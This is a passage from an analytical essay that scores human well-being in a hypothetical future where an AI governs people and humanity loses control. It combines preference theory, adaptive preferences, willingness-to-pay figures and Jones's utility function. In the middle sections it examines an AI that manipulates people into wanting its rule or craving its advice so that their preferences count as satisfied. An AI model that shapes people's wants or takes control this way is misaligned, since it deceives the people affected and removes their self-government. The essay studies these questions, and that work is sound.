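A preference theorist can answer that few people want only the feelings. Someone who says she would plug in may also want her children to be safe and her friends to like her, and the machine can't give her either. Heathwood finds it hard to believe that we could benefit the rare person who has no such wishes by giving her things that will never interest her. The two intuitions conflict, and neither seems strong enough to settle the matter.

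Bramble's objection is weaker when applied to control. The gifted administrator who has always loathed making decisions and is delighted to hand them over seems much less likely to be making a mistake than someone who exchanges her friends for simulations. This may be because a preference theory is right about control even if it is wrong about reality. Or we may be used to people who let a spouse or a boss decide things for them, and forget that those people can usually change their minds.

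### Wants that adapt to what is available

In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, used the story to explain adaptive preferences, which are wants that people have unconsciously fitted to what they can get. If only wants matter, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, because he no longer wants them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so Elster thinks we can hardly use his wants to justify keeping them from him.

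Richard Holton raises a further objection in his preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes*. If people's wants adapted without limit, those wants would be satisfied whatever we did, so the goal of satisfying them would give us no guidance. A scorer would have the same problem with a population that could learn to like any ruler.

The standard worry is about people in much worse conditions than the test case. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes people who report more well-being than their circumstances warrant. The extreme case is Arneson's contented slave, who counts as doing well on a theory of actual preferences because he wants so little. We resist this conclusion partly because slavery is unjust however the slave feels. But most of us also think freedom would be good for him, and a theory of actual preferences supports this only if he would come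 to want it.

Unlike the fox, people who grow up under AI management never wanted what they lack. They are more like an orphan described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, who has trained as a monk since early childhood. Someone offers him work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener, but he stays because he has no idea what either life would be like. He might have been happier as a gardener, but he has no frustrated wish for a scorer to count.

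A numerical example shows how much the score depends on whose preferences count. Suppose that people who grow up governing themselves want comfort with a strength of 3, friends with a strength of 4 and a say in their lives with a strength of 3. People who grow up under the AI want comfort and friends just as much, but instead of a say they want the AI to decide for them, also with a strength of 3. Everyone has comfort and friends in both futures. Each score in the table is the total strength of the fulfilled wishes minus the total strength of the frustrated ones.

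| Whose preferences count | Self-governed future | Test case |
|---|---|---|
| People before the handover | 10 | 4 |
| People who grew up under the AI | 4 | 10 |
| Only wishes that both groups share | 7 | 7 |
| In each future, the people who live there | 10 | 10 |

In these units, d is 6 by the earlier preferences, −6 by the later ones, and 0 by either of the other two methods.

The shared preferences leave out control, the only thing on which the groups disagree, so they are a less fair compromise than they seem. Any scorer who uses them will give control no value, however much one group cares about it.

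The case for earlier preferences is that the people who have them must decide whether to hand over control. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) discusses Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values spontaneity and risk but expects to value security and status in twenty years. Parfit argues that the young man can't rationally give equal weight to values he now thinks worthless. A voter who regards contentment under an AI as a corruption of human values can reject the handover for the same reason. But a scorer can't use her vote to judge how well later generations would live. They are different people, and on a preference theory their well-being depends on what they want.

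Even within one life, earlier preferences have a weak claim to be satisfied. From age 7 to 24, Parfit wanted above all to be a poet. He later lost the wish, though he thought no less of poetry. He says most of us would find it hard to believe that his old wish gave him a strong reason to write poems.

Using the preferences of whoever lives in each future avoids this problem but produces a tie. Parfit's essay suggests breaking such ties by comparing how strong the preferences are. If he would be mildly glad to have gone to a party but very glad to have stayed at home with *King Lear*, the evening at home is better for him. In the test case, though, the AI can affect the strength of people's preferences. If it raises people to want its guidance with a strength of 8 instead of 3, the test case scores 15, more than the self-governed future, although people's lives are otherwise the same.

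A better basis for trusting one set of preferences over another is how people came to have them. If someone has lived under both arrangements and prefers the AI, she has changed her mind. But if she prefers it because she has given up hope of anything else, her earlier preference is better evidence of what is good for her. For people born later, how far to trust their preference for the AI's rule depends on what the AI did to produce it.

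### An AI that shapes the wants it satisfies

*Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* treats a preference as satisfied if and only if what the person prefers is the case, whether or not she knows it. On that definition, an AI can satisfy preferences in two ways, by giving people what they want or by making them want what they already have. If its goal is to satisfy as many preferences as possible, the second way will often be easier.

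In an example from his essay, Parfit offers to make you addicted to a drug. You will wake each morning with a very strong desire for an injection, which is neither pleasant nor painful, and he promises you a lifetime's free supply. Suppose the morning desire has a strength of 5 and your regret about being an addict has a strength of 2. On a theory that adds up fulfilled desires, you gain 3 units a day, so Parfit has improved your life. An AI could get the same result by making people crave its advice every morning.

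Parfit points out that excluding desires people would rather not have would also exclude the desire to be out of pain, since people in pain would rather not have it. He recommends the whole-life version, because you would never choose the life of an addict. But this helps only if the AI doesn't shape people's preferences about their whole lives. If it does, they will not wish their lives had been different after a lifetime of its advice, and the whole-life version will score those lives well too.

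Asking whether people approve of their own wants doesn't solve the problem either. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes but wishes she wanted to. She approves of obedience, but her reluctance seems more autonomous than that approval.

Colburn proposes a different test. He thinks adaptive preferences undermine autonomy because they depend on covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains them. The fox could hardly go on calling the grapes sour if he realised he did so only because they were out of reach. By contrast, a Buddhist who deliberately trains herself to want less knows why her wants have changed. Colburn accepts that some wants, such as hunger, can form unconsciously without being objectionable.

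This test is useful here because the people know the AI governs them but may not know why they like its rule. The AI could tell them how it brought them up and let them see how self-governing people live. If they still prefer its rule, covert influence is no longer a good reason to discount their preference. Requiring preferences to be informed helps in a similar way, because full information would include what the monk never learned about gardening and what the AI did to make its rule attractive.

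Neither condition gives a scorer everything she needs. Suppose she concludes that the AI manipulated people into wanting it to decide, and removes that wish from the table. Scored by the later preferences, the test case falls from 10 to 7 and the self-governed future rises from 4 to 7, so the two are equal. This removes the credit the AI got for satisfying a wish it had planted, but people still don't want a say, so lacking one doesn't lower the score.

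The scorer can find a loss only by counting a wish that people would have had with better information or a different upbringing. James Griffin's caviar example, which Heathwood quotes, shows why this is awkward. Griffin might want caviar if he fully appreciated it, but he doesn't want it now, and giving it to him now wouldn't benefit him. Some philosophers therefore ask what an informed version of the person would want for him as he actually is. But the informed Griffin might despise the ignorant one and wish him ill. If we add that the informed Griffin must want what is good for the ignorant one, we are defining a person's good in terms of itself.

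The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a stricter conclusion. If a theory says that something benefits a person who doesn't want it, on the grounds that she would want it if she were informed, it is an objective-list theory that uses hypothetical desires to find out what belongs on the list. Giving special weight to autonomous preferences is a smaller step towards an objective list. A theorist can say that manipulated wants aren't really the person's own without claiming that autonomy is good for everyone, so a nun who freely vows obedience would still lose nothing. But the theorist has to explain which influences are acceptable, since parents and teachers shape children's wants too. If the explanation is that people are better off when they form their own views, the theory treats autonomy as an objective good after all.

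Informed preferences can also be strange. John Rawls imagined a talented person whose chief aim is to count blades of grass. If she knows everything else she could achieve and still prefers to count grass, the informed version implies that this is the best life for her. Anyone who rejects that conclusion probably has some standard of a good life besides preference, as does anyone who thinks a fully informed population would be wrong to prefer being ruled.

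### Wishes about humanity and the stranger on the train

The wish for control discussed so far is about one's own life. People may also want humanity to govern itself, including in places they will never visit and after they are dead. Whether this wish affects their well-being is a separate question.

Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him about her ambitions. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, though he knows they will never meet again. If every fulfilled desire improves a person's life, her success would improve his even if he never heard of it. In his essay, Parfit calls the same conclusion implausible in the similar case of a sick stranger who recovers.

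One solution, which Parfit calls the Success Theory, is to count only desires about one's own life. In his example, a flood destroys Venice after his death. If he merely wanted the city to survive, his life was no worse. But if he spent fifty years trying to save it, his life's work was in vain, and on the Success Theory his life went less well than we thought. A woman who spent her career strengthening democratic institutions could therefore lose a great deal in a handover, even one that happens after she dies. If she had only hoped that humanity would stay in charge, the disappointment of that hope would not make her life worse, though she could still lose her own say.

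Heathwood thinks this kind of restriction may exclude too much, because people can care as intensely about their team winning as about anything in their own lives. He suggests counting a fulfilled desire only if the person is aware of it. The stranger's success then doesn't benefit Parfit, but a fan who watches her team win is better off. People in the test case know that humanity has lost control, so a spectator who wanted humanity to govern itself is worse off on the awareness view but not on the Success Theory. The awareness view also has a drawback, since it implies that a secret affair can't harm a faithful spouse who never learns of it and whose life is otherwise unaffected.

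Some wishes about humanity are moral. The philosopher Robert Adams points out that people may refuse to abase themselves out of respect for human dignity, even when refusing harms them greatly and helps no one else. A person could oppose AI rule in this spirit while expecting to live better under it, so subtracting the full strength of her opposition from her well-being would be a mistake. Heathwood would still allow some benefit when people embrace an ideal wholeheartedly, so there is no sharp line between moral wishes and wishes that affect well-being.

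### Turning a preference into a sum of money

Economists can price a loss either by how much a person would pay to avoid it (willingness to pay) or by how much she would need to receive to put up with it (willingness to accept). The two amounts should be close for small losses, but they can be very far apart for the loss of control, even if her preferences are perfectly consistent.

Jones's function shows why. With γ = 2, a person who consumes today's American average has a flow utility of 7 − 1 = 6. If losing control would cost her d units a year, the most she would pay is the share x of her consumption for which

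7 − 1/(1 − x) = 6 − d, so x = d/(1 + d).

The least she would accept is the extra consumption y for which

7 − 1/(1 + y) − d = 6, so y = d/(1 − d), provided that d is below 1.

| Control loss d | Would pay per year to avoid it | Would accept per year to bear it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $3,600 | $4,400 |
| 0.5 | $13,300 | $40,000 |
| 0.9 | $18,900 | $360,000 |
| 3 | $30,000 | no sum is enough |

Her payment can never exceed her income, but her compensation has no limit. Extra consumption can add at most one unit of utility, so no amount of money makes up for a loss of one unit or more. With log utility some sum is always enough, but a loss of 3 units would require compensation of about 19 times today's consumption every year.

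Someone who already has 55 times today's consumption is even harder to compensate. More money can add at most 0.018 units, so no payment can make up for a larger loss. Yet if she lost half a unit through lack of control, she would give up 96 per cent of her consumption to get it back.

Irreversibility widens the gap further. If a thief takes your bicycle, you won't need much more than the price of another to be as well off as before. Nobody sells a replacement for self-government, so no such price limits what people may reasonably demand for giving it up permanently.

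People also can't try an irreversible handover and change their minds. Suppose a woman with 40 years to live thinks there is an even chance that she won't mind losing control and an even chance that it will leave her 0.8 units a year worse off. If she can take control back after a trial year, her expected loss is 0.4 units in total, or 0.01 units a year averaged over the 40 years. She would pay about $400 a year to avoid the handover, or accept about the same amount to agree to it. If the handover is permanent, her expected loss is 0.4 units every year. She would pay about $11,400 a year to avoid it, but would need about $26,700 a year to agree to it.

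Actual surveys would probably find an even larger gap because of status quo bias. A scorer might want to correct for the bias, but she shouldn't remove the whole gap, since the figures above show one even without the bias.

Which price to use depends partly on who has a right to control. If people are entitled to govern themselves, anyone who wants to take over needs their agreement, so willingness to accept is the right measure. Willingness to pay treats control as something they have to buy. It also gives little weight to the poor, because someone who lives on $4,000 a year can't offer $13,300, however much she wants a say.

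What people would pay to keep or regain control, and what they would accept to give it up, can reflect more than their own well-being. A person might pay to keep humanity in charge after her death, just as she might donate to save Venice, because she values the outcome even if it doesn't benefit her. The amounts also depend on when people are asked. People who now govern themselves might refuse any sum to give up control of their lives permanently, while their great-grandchildren, who grew up under the AI, might pay nothing to get it back.

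## Putting the verdicts into numbers

A scorer who can't estimate the control loss d can still calculate how large it would have to be to change a ranking. The break-even loss is the value of d at which the test case and a rival future get the same score. The calculations below illustrate how Jones's flow utility behaves when a term for control is added. His paper has no such term, so these are not his results.

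### Break-even losses

Jones sets the constant ū so that a year of life today scores 6 whatever the value of γ. The break-even loss against today is therefore the test case's score minus 6. But people who kept control would probably get richer too. American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870, and at 2 per cent growth consumption doubles in 35 years. So the last column of the table compares the test case with a future in which people govern themselves and consume only twice as much as today.

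| γ | Test case before subtracting d | Break-even loss against today | As a share of today's value | Break-even loss against doubled consumption with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 10 | 4 | 67% | 3.3 |
| 2 | 6.98 | 0.98 | 16% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 6.50 | 0.50 | 8% | 0.12 |

With γ = 2, a self-governed future that doubles its wealth once gets half of all the benefit further wealth can offer. If it eventually becomes as rich as the test case, the break-even loss is zero, so any loss of control decides the ranking.

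A loss of control can also be expressed as lost wealth. Suppose d is 0.5. With log utility, being 55 times as rich without control is as good as being 33 times as rich with it, because 55 × e^(−0.5) is about 33. With γ = 2, the test case scores 6.48, which a self-governing person reaches at 1.9 times today's consumption. With γ = 3, a self-governing person matches the test case's score at today's consumption, so the loss of control cancels the entire 55-fold gain.

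Longer lives make the break-even loss much larger. With γ = 2 and no discounting, 200 years at 6.98 − d are worth the same as 100 years at 6 when d is 3.98. In his second model, Jones discounts the future at 1 per cent a year on top of the death rate, which falls from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent with AI. A constant flow of utility is then worth the flow divided by 0.02 without AI and by 0.015 with it. Setting (6.98 − d)/0.015 equal to 6/0.02 gives a break-even loss of 2.48. Both results assume that people get the extra years only if they hand over control. If self-governing people on today's incomes lived just as long, the break-even loss would return to 0.98.

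A control loss also reduces the extinction risk worth taking. Suppose a planner can either keep life as it is today or take a one-off gamble that ends in the test case or extinction. With γ = 2 and equal lifespans, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 6/(6.98 − d). That is 14 per cent if d is 0, 7 per cent if d is 0.5, and zero once d reaches 0.98.

### Subtracting, multiplying or setting a threshold

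Subtracting d treats control as a separate good that is worth the same to rich and poor. This suits any theory that adds up independent items, whether they are pleasures and pains, satisfied and frustrated wishes, or the goods on most objective lists.

Some people think control affects how much the other goods are worth. A career or a marriage might be good for someone mainly because she chose it, so losing control would remove part of its value. A scorer with this view would multiply flow utility by 1 − k, where k is the fraction of a year's value that is lost. For γ of 1, 2 and 3, the break-even values of k are 40, 14 and 8 per cent against today, and 33, 7 and 2 per cent against the doubling future.

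With log utility, the choice between subtracting and multiplying matters, because a 10 per cent cut in utility is 0.6 units at today's consumption and 1 unit at 55 times as much. With γ = 2 the cuts are 0.6 and 0.7 units, so the two methods nearly agree. But multiplying gives absurd results for the very poor. Someone on $4,000 a year has a flow utility of 7 − 10 = −3 in Jones's function. Multiplying that by 0.9 gives −2.7, so losing control would appear to make her better off.

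A third method sets a threshold and lets no amount of wealth make up for falling below it. It suits perfectionists who think that enough of the higher goods outweighs any quantity of the lower ones, and list theorists who think the same about autonomy. The simplest version ranks futures by control first and uses wealth only to break ties. That version handles risk badly, because avoiding a one-in-a-billion chance of losing control would count for more than curing every disease. It also has trouble ranking extinction, since nobody would be left to have control or lack it.

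A cap works better. A scorer could say that a year without control is worth at most 5 units, however rich people are. The test case would then be worse than today but far better than extinction. The drawback is that the score jumps at some threshold of control, which somebody has to set. If an AI returned just enough decisions to people to lift them over that threshold, the score would jump from 5 to 6.98.

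With γ = 2, subtraction produces something close to a threshold, since no income makes up for a loss of 1 unit against today or 0.5 against the doubling future. This effect comes from the low value of extra money and disappears with log utility, so it isn't evidence that control is especially important. Anyone who believes in a real threshold should therefore build one in rather than rely on γ.

### What each theory puts into the loss

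The table gives the sign of d on each theory when the rival is an equally rich future that people govern themselves.

| Theory | Sign of d | Source of the loss or gain | Method that suits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective list with autonomy | positive | fewer important options and choices | subtract, or set a threshold |
| Objective list without autonomy | zero or slightly positive | large public achievements, perhaps self-respect | subtract |
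| Perfectionism | positive, but small if people keep demanding pursuits | shorter-reaching plans | multiply, or set a threshold |
| Hedonism | positive, zero or negative | any change in how people feel | subtract |
| Preference satisfaction, by preferences before the handover | positive | a frustrated wish for a say | subtract |
| Preference satisfaction, by preferences formed under the AI | zero or negative | no such wish, or a wish for guidance | subtract |

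For several of these theories, d differs from person to person, and an average can hide this. Suppose that 30 per cent of people would lose 1.5 units and everyone else nothing. The average loss is 0.45, just below the 0.48 at which the test case and the doubling future break even, so the test case scores slightly higher. Yet that 30 per cent would be worse off than people are today, and no amount of money could compensate them.

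### Where the weights could come from

Economists can ask people what they would trade for control. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues compiled 136 aspects of well-being from philosophy, psychology and economics for *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (working paper 2012, journal version 2014). They gave about 4,600 Americans imaginary choices between two options that differed in two to six of these aspects over the next four years. Each aspect was "slightly", "somewhat" or "much" higher in one option. Some choices were personal, and others were votes on a national policy that would affect everybody.

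The researchers estimated how strongly each aspect affected people's answers. A weight of 0.27 means that the average answer shifts by 27 per cent of the response scale when an aspect goes from being much higher in one option to being much higher in the other.

| Aspect | Weight in personal choices | Weight in policy votes |
|---|---|---|
| Overall well-being of you and your family | 0.46 | 0.33 |
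| Health | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Financial security | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Having many options and the freedom to choose among them | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Sense of control over your life | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| How happy you feel | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Ability to shape and influence the things around you | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Material standard of living | 0.11 | 0.06 |

In policy votes, only freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power had a higher weight than having options. Free speech and the ability to take part in politics had a weight of 0.29. These figures are evidence against a score that includes consumption but leaves out control.

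The survey's weights can't settle the ranking, because the value of d they imply depends on what extra income is assumed to provide. Suppose that a "much higher" standard of living means twice today's consumption, which is worth half a unit with γ = 2. Much more control would then be worth 0.27/0.11 times as much, or 1.2 units, which is well above the break-even loss against the doubling future. But money also buys financial security. If a doubling of income provides both that and the higher standard of living, their combined weight is 0.45 and much more control is worth only 0.3 units, which is below the break-even loss.

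The survey's design also makes it a poor guide to the size of a loss. An aspect that was "slightly higher" had three quarters of the effect of one that was "much higher", so people seem to have responded more to which option was better than to how much better it was. The changes in the survey lasted four years, while the handover in the test case is permanent. Social status and power over other people had negative weights, although other research finds that people care a lot about status. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that these answers reflect the preferences people want to have. Some economists consider those preferences a better guide to welfare than the ones behind actual choices.

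Even perfect answers would give weights only for small changes from the lives people lead now. If a scorer applied the weight that Jones's function gives an extra dollar near today's consumption to a 55-fold increase, the increase would count for 54 units, while the function itself gives 0.98. A fixed weight on control would probably understate the harm of losing all of it, because losing the last of one's control probably hurts more than losing a little.

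Benjamin and colleagues explain that, even for large changes, a fall in an index with fixed weights means the person is worse off if people's preferences are convex, meaning roughly that they like a balance of goods better than extremes. If the index rises, she could be better or worse off. In the test case, the huge credit for consumption would make the index rise, so a scorer couldn't tell from it which she was.

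A later survey, reported in *What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), fixes some of these problems. The researchers collected over half a million choices about 126 aspects from 896 people online. They measured each aspect on a scale from 0 to 100 and asked people where they currently stood. They also gave a range of estimates to allow for answers meant to look good. Family, money and health ranked highest, with especially high weights on financial freedom and security. So the low weight on material living standards in the older survey doesn't mean that people care little about money.

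The later survey also found large differences between individuals, but not between demographic groups. A scorer therefore can't estimate d for a population just from its age or income. People's current level of an aspect predicted how much they valued it, so the weights of people who have control may not apply to people who grew up without it.

An objective-list theorist may reject all such weights. On her theory, the poet Samantha benefits from a poem she thinks worthless, so a survey that gave the poem a weight of zero for her would measure the wrong thing. A theorist who picks the goods herself and then weights them by public demand has partly adopted a preference theory. Benjamin and colleagues would reply that letting experts choose the weights is paternalistic. They also point out that existing indices such as the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines longevity, education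 and income, use ad hoc weights.

The list theorist's best alternative is to compare whole lives, such as those of the boatbuilders Ines and Marta, and ask how much extra happiness would make up for the missing control. These comparisons are judgements about what is good for people, as the theory requires, but they come from a few philosophers and vary between them. Researchers could ask many people to make the same comparisons and treat their answers as evidence of what is valuable, without assuming that things are valuable because people want them.

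Hedonists can adapt the method more easily. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that anyone who equates welfare with life satisfaction could ask people to predict how satisfied they would be, instead of asking what they would choose. A hedonist would ask which option people expect to feel better, though people who have never lived under an AI may predict this badly.

### Mixing the theories

Most scorers will not be certain which theory is right. In its 2020 survey, PhilPeople asked philosophers about both the experience machine and well-being, and 967 answered the question on well-being.

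| Theory | Accept or lean towards it | Endorse it and no other |
|---|---|---|
| Objective list | 53% | 50% |
| Desire satisfaction | 19% | 15% |
| Hedonism or experientialism | 13% | 10% |
| Other answers | 25% | – |

The shares in the first column add up to more than 100 per cent because people could endorse several views. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023), the article on the survey, gives the same shares for the three theories but puts other answers at 20 per cent. Thirteen people wrote in a hybrid view.

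One way to use such disagreement is to weight each theory's d by one's credence in the theory, meaning one's degree of confidence that it is true. Suppose a scorer has a credence of 0.5 in an objective list with a d of 1.5, 0.3 in a preference theory with a d of 0.5, and 0.2 in hedonism with a d of zero. A loss of 1.5 is a little over a fifth of ū, which is roughly what autonomy would get as one of five equally weighted goods. The expected loss is

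0.5 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.90.

| γ | Today | Test case with d = 0.90 | Doubled consumption with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 6 | 9.11 | 6.69 |
| 2 | 6 | 6.08 | 6.50 |
| 3 | 6 | 5.60 | 6.38 |

With γ = 2, the test case scores slightly higher than today and lower than the doubling future. With log utility it scores higher than both, and with γ = 3 it scores lower than both. Moving from γ = 2 to log utility raises the test case's score by 3 units, twice the largest gap between the theories. Choosing γ therefore probably deserves more of an economist's effort than arguing about autonomy.

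The narrow win over today is also fragile. Among philosophers who endorse exactly one of the three theories, 66 per cent choose objective lists, 20 per cent desire satisfaction and 13 per cent hedonism. Using those shares as credences raises the expected loss to 1.10 and lowers the test case to 5.88, below today. But there is little reason to use them as credences, because the survey counted philosophers without measuring the strength of their arguments, and it didn't cover what belongs on the list. With the original credences, moving half of the credence in objective lists to a list without autonomy and with a d of zero would give an expected loss of 0.53. The test case would then score well above today and only 0.04 below the doubling future.

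A scorer can also handle disagreement between theories without averaging. If she follows her most probable theory, she would use a d of 1.5 and rank the test case below today. If she instead gives each theory votes in proportion to its credence, the test case would split the votes evenly with today and lose to the doubling future by 80 per cent to 20. But the preference theory scores the doubling future only 0.02 units above the test case, and voting ignores how small that difference is. Averaging takes the size of each difference into account, but only works if the units are comparable across theories.

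### Comparing units across theories

The mixture treats a unit of list value, a unit of pleasure and a unit of satisfied preference as equal, though none of the theories implies that they are. A hedonist can multiply all her scores by ten without changing her rankings, but in the mixture this would give hedonism ten times the weight.

With γ = 2, the test case scores 0.52 units below today on the list theory, 0.48 above on the preference theory and 0.98 above on hedonism. Weighted by credence in each theory, the loss is 0.26 units and the combined gains are 0.34, which puts the test case 0.08 ahead. That lead would disappear if a unit on the list theory were worth about a third more than a unit on the other two. Nobody knows how to compare units across theories that accurately, so the lead means very little.

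The calculation above sets the exchange rate by assuming that death scores 0 and a year of life today scores 6 on every theory. This convention is convenient, but theorists could object. A hedonist who thinks that most people's days are only slightly pleasant may see much less value in an ordinary year than a list theorist who counts friendship and knowledge.

Another convention gives each theory an equal range, with its worst option at 0 and its best at 1. The three options then get these scores:

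| | Today | Test case | Doubled consumption with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective list (credence 0.5) | 0.51 | 0 | 1 |
| Preference theory (0.3) | 0 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Hedonism (0.2) | 0 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Weighted average | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.90 |

The order is the same as before, and the test case's lead over today looks much larger. But the result depends on which options are in the table. If extinction is added as a fourth option, it ranks worst on every theory, and the lead shrinks from 0.23 to 0.01, although nothing about today or the test case has changed.

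The 6.98 also isn't a hedonist score, even when d is zero. If great wealth did nothing for people's moods, a hedonist would score the test case at 6, and the weighted average would drop from 6.08 to 5.89, again below today's score. A consistent mixture has to replace the whole function for each theory, including the value of money, not just the loss.

The ranking of the doubling future above the test case is more robust. It holds under both conventions, in the vote, and when the hedonist ignores wealth. With γ = 2 and these credences, reversing it would require a much smaller loss on the list theory or considerably more confidence in hedonism.

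### Whether the theories agree in practice

Some utilitarians think the choice between theories of well-being matters little in practice because the theories mostly recommend the same things. Health and friendship are on most objective lists, people want them, and they feel good. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025), wealth is valuable only as a means to something else, and money spent on curing a painful disease does good under all the theories.

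The table tests this claim on four choices, using γ = 2 and the same values of d as in the mixture.

| Choice | Objective list (d = 1.5) | Preference theory (d = 0.5) | Hedonism (d = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test case or extinction | test case | test case | test case |
| Test case or today | today | test case | test case |
| Test case or doubled consumption with control | doubled consumption | doubled consumption, by 0.02 | test case |
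| Test case or equal wealth with control | equal wealth with control | equal wealth with control | tie |

All the theories rank a comfortable life without control far above no life. Their verdicts on this would differ only if d were close to 7. Their verdicts also nearly match on the last choice, since none of them ranks the test case higher. They differ on the two middle choices, which offer more wealth in exchange for less control.

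Evidence from ordinary choices shows a similar pattern. In an earlier working paper, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues gave people pairs of hypothetical alternatives and asked which one they would choose and which would give them higher subjective well-being, such as happiness. The two answers usually matched, but the differences were systematic. After allowing for predicted well-being, control over one's life helped to explain people's choices, as did a sense of purpose, their family's happiness and social status.

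So the claim that the theories agree in practice is fair for most public policy, which seldom sets happiness against control. It fails for the test case, which keeps pleasure and wealth high but removes a good that only some theories count. Theories that count both control and health as goods can also disagree about which to protect first, and a scorer needs to know those priorities to choose between futures.

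### Errors to look for in someone else's score

Keeping ū fixed is the easiest error to miss. It credits people in the test case with control they no longer have. One can correct this by either subtracting d or lowering ū, but not both.

A scorer can also go wrong by changing γ without adjusting ū. Moving from log utility to γ = 2 while keeping ū at 6 lowers the value of a year at today's consumption from 6 to 5. The scorer can catch this error by checking that the function still gives 6 at that consumption level.

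An unstated baseline can matter as much as d. Jones's first model compares AI with no growth, while his second allows 2 per cent growth without it. An extension of the first model on the Effective Altruism Forum adds 2 per cent growth in the years when the AI is off and spreads the extinction risk over time. In most settings these changes have a modest effect, but in one they cut the best length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15, and in another the planner no longer runs it at all. It helps to know what the alternative future is and whether its people also get richer and live longer. A score that compares the test case in 40 years' time with life today leaves out 40 years of ordinary growth, which at 2 per cent would more than double consumption.

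Double counting is harder to spot because the same good can appear under different names. A sense of control, the freedom to choose and the ability to influence one's surroundings all had substantial weights in the 2012 survey, and their sum would be 0.82, nearly twice the weight on family well-being. Benjamin and colleagues propose testing for this overlap by asking people how much health they would trade for more control, for more options, and for both together. If people would give up 3 points of health for control, 4 for options and only 5 for both, the two aspects overlap by 2 points.

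A scorer who mixes theories can make a related mistake by adding their losses. The list theory's 1.5 units and the preference theory's 0.5 are rival estimates of what one person loses, so the scorer should weight them by credence. Adding them gives a d of 2 and a score of 4.98, which is lower than the score any of the three theories gives the test case.
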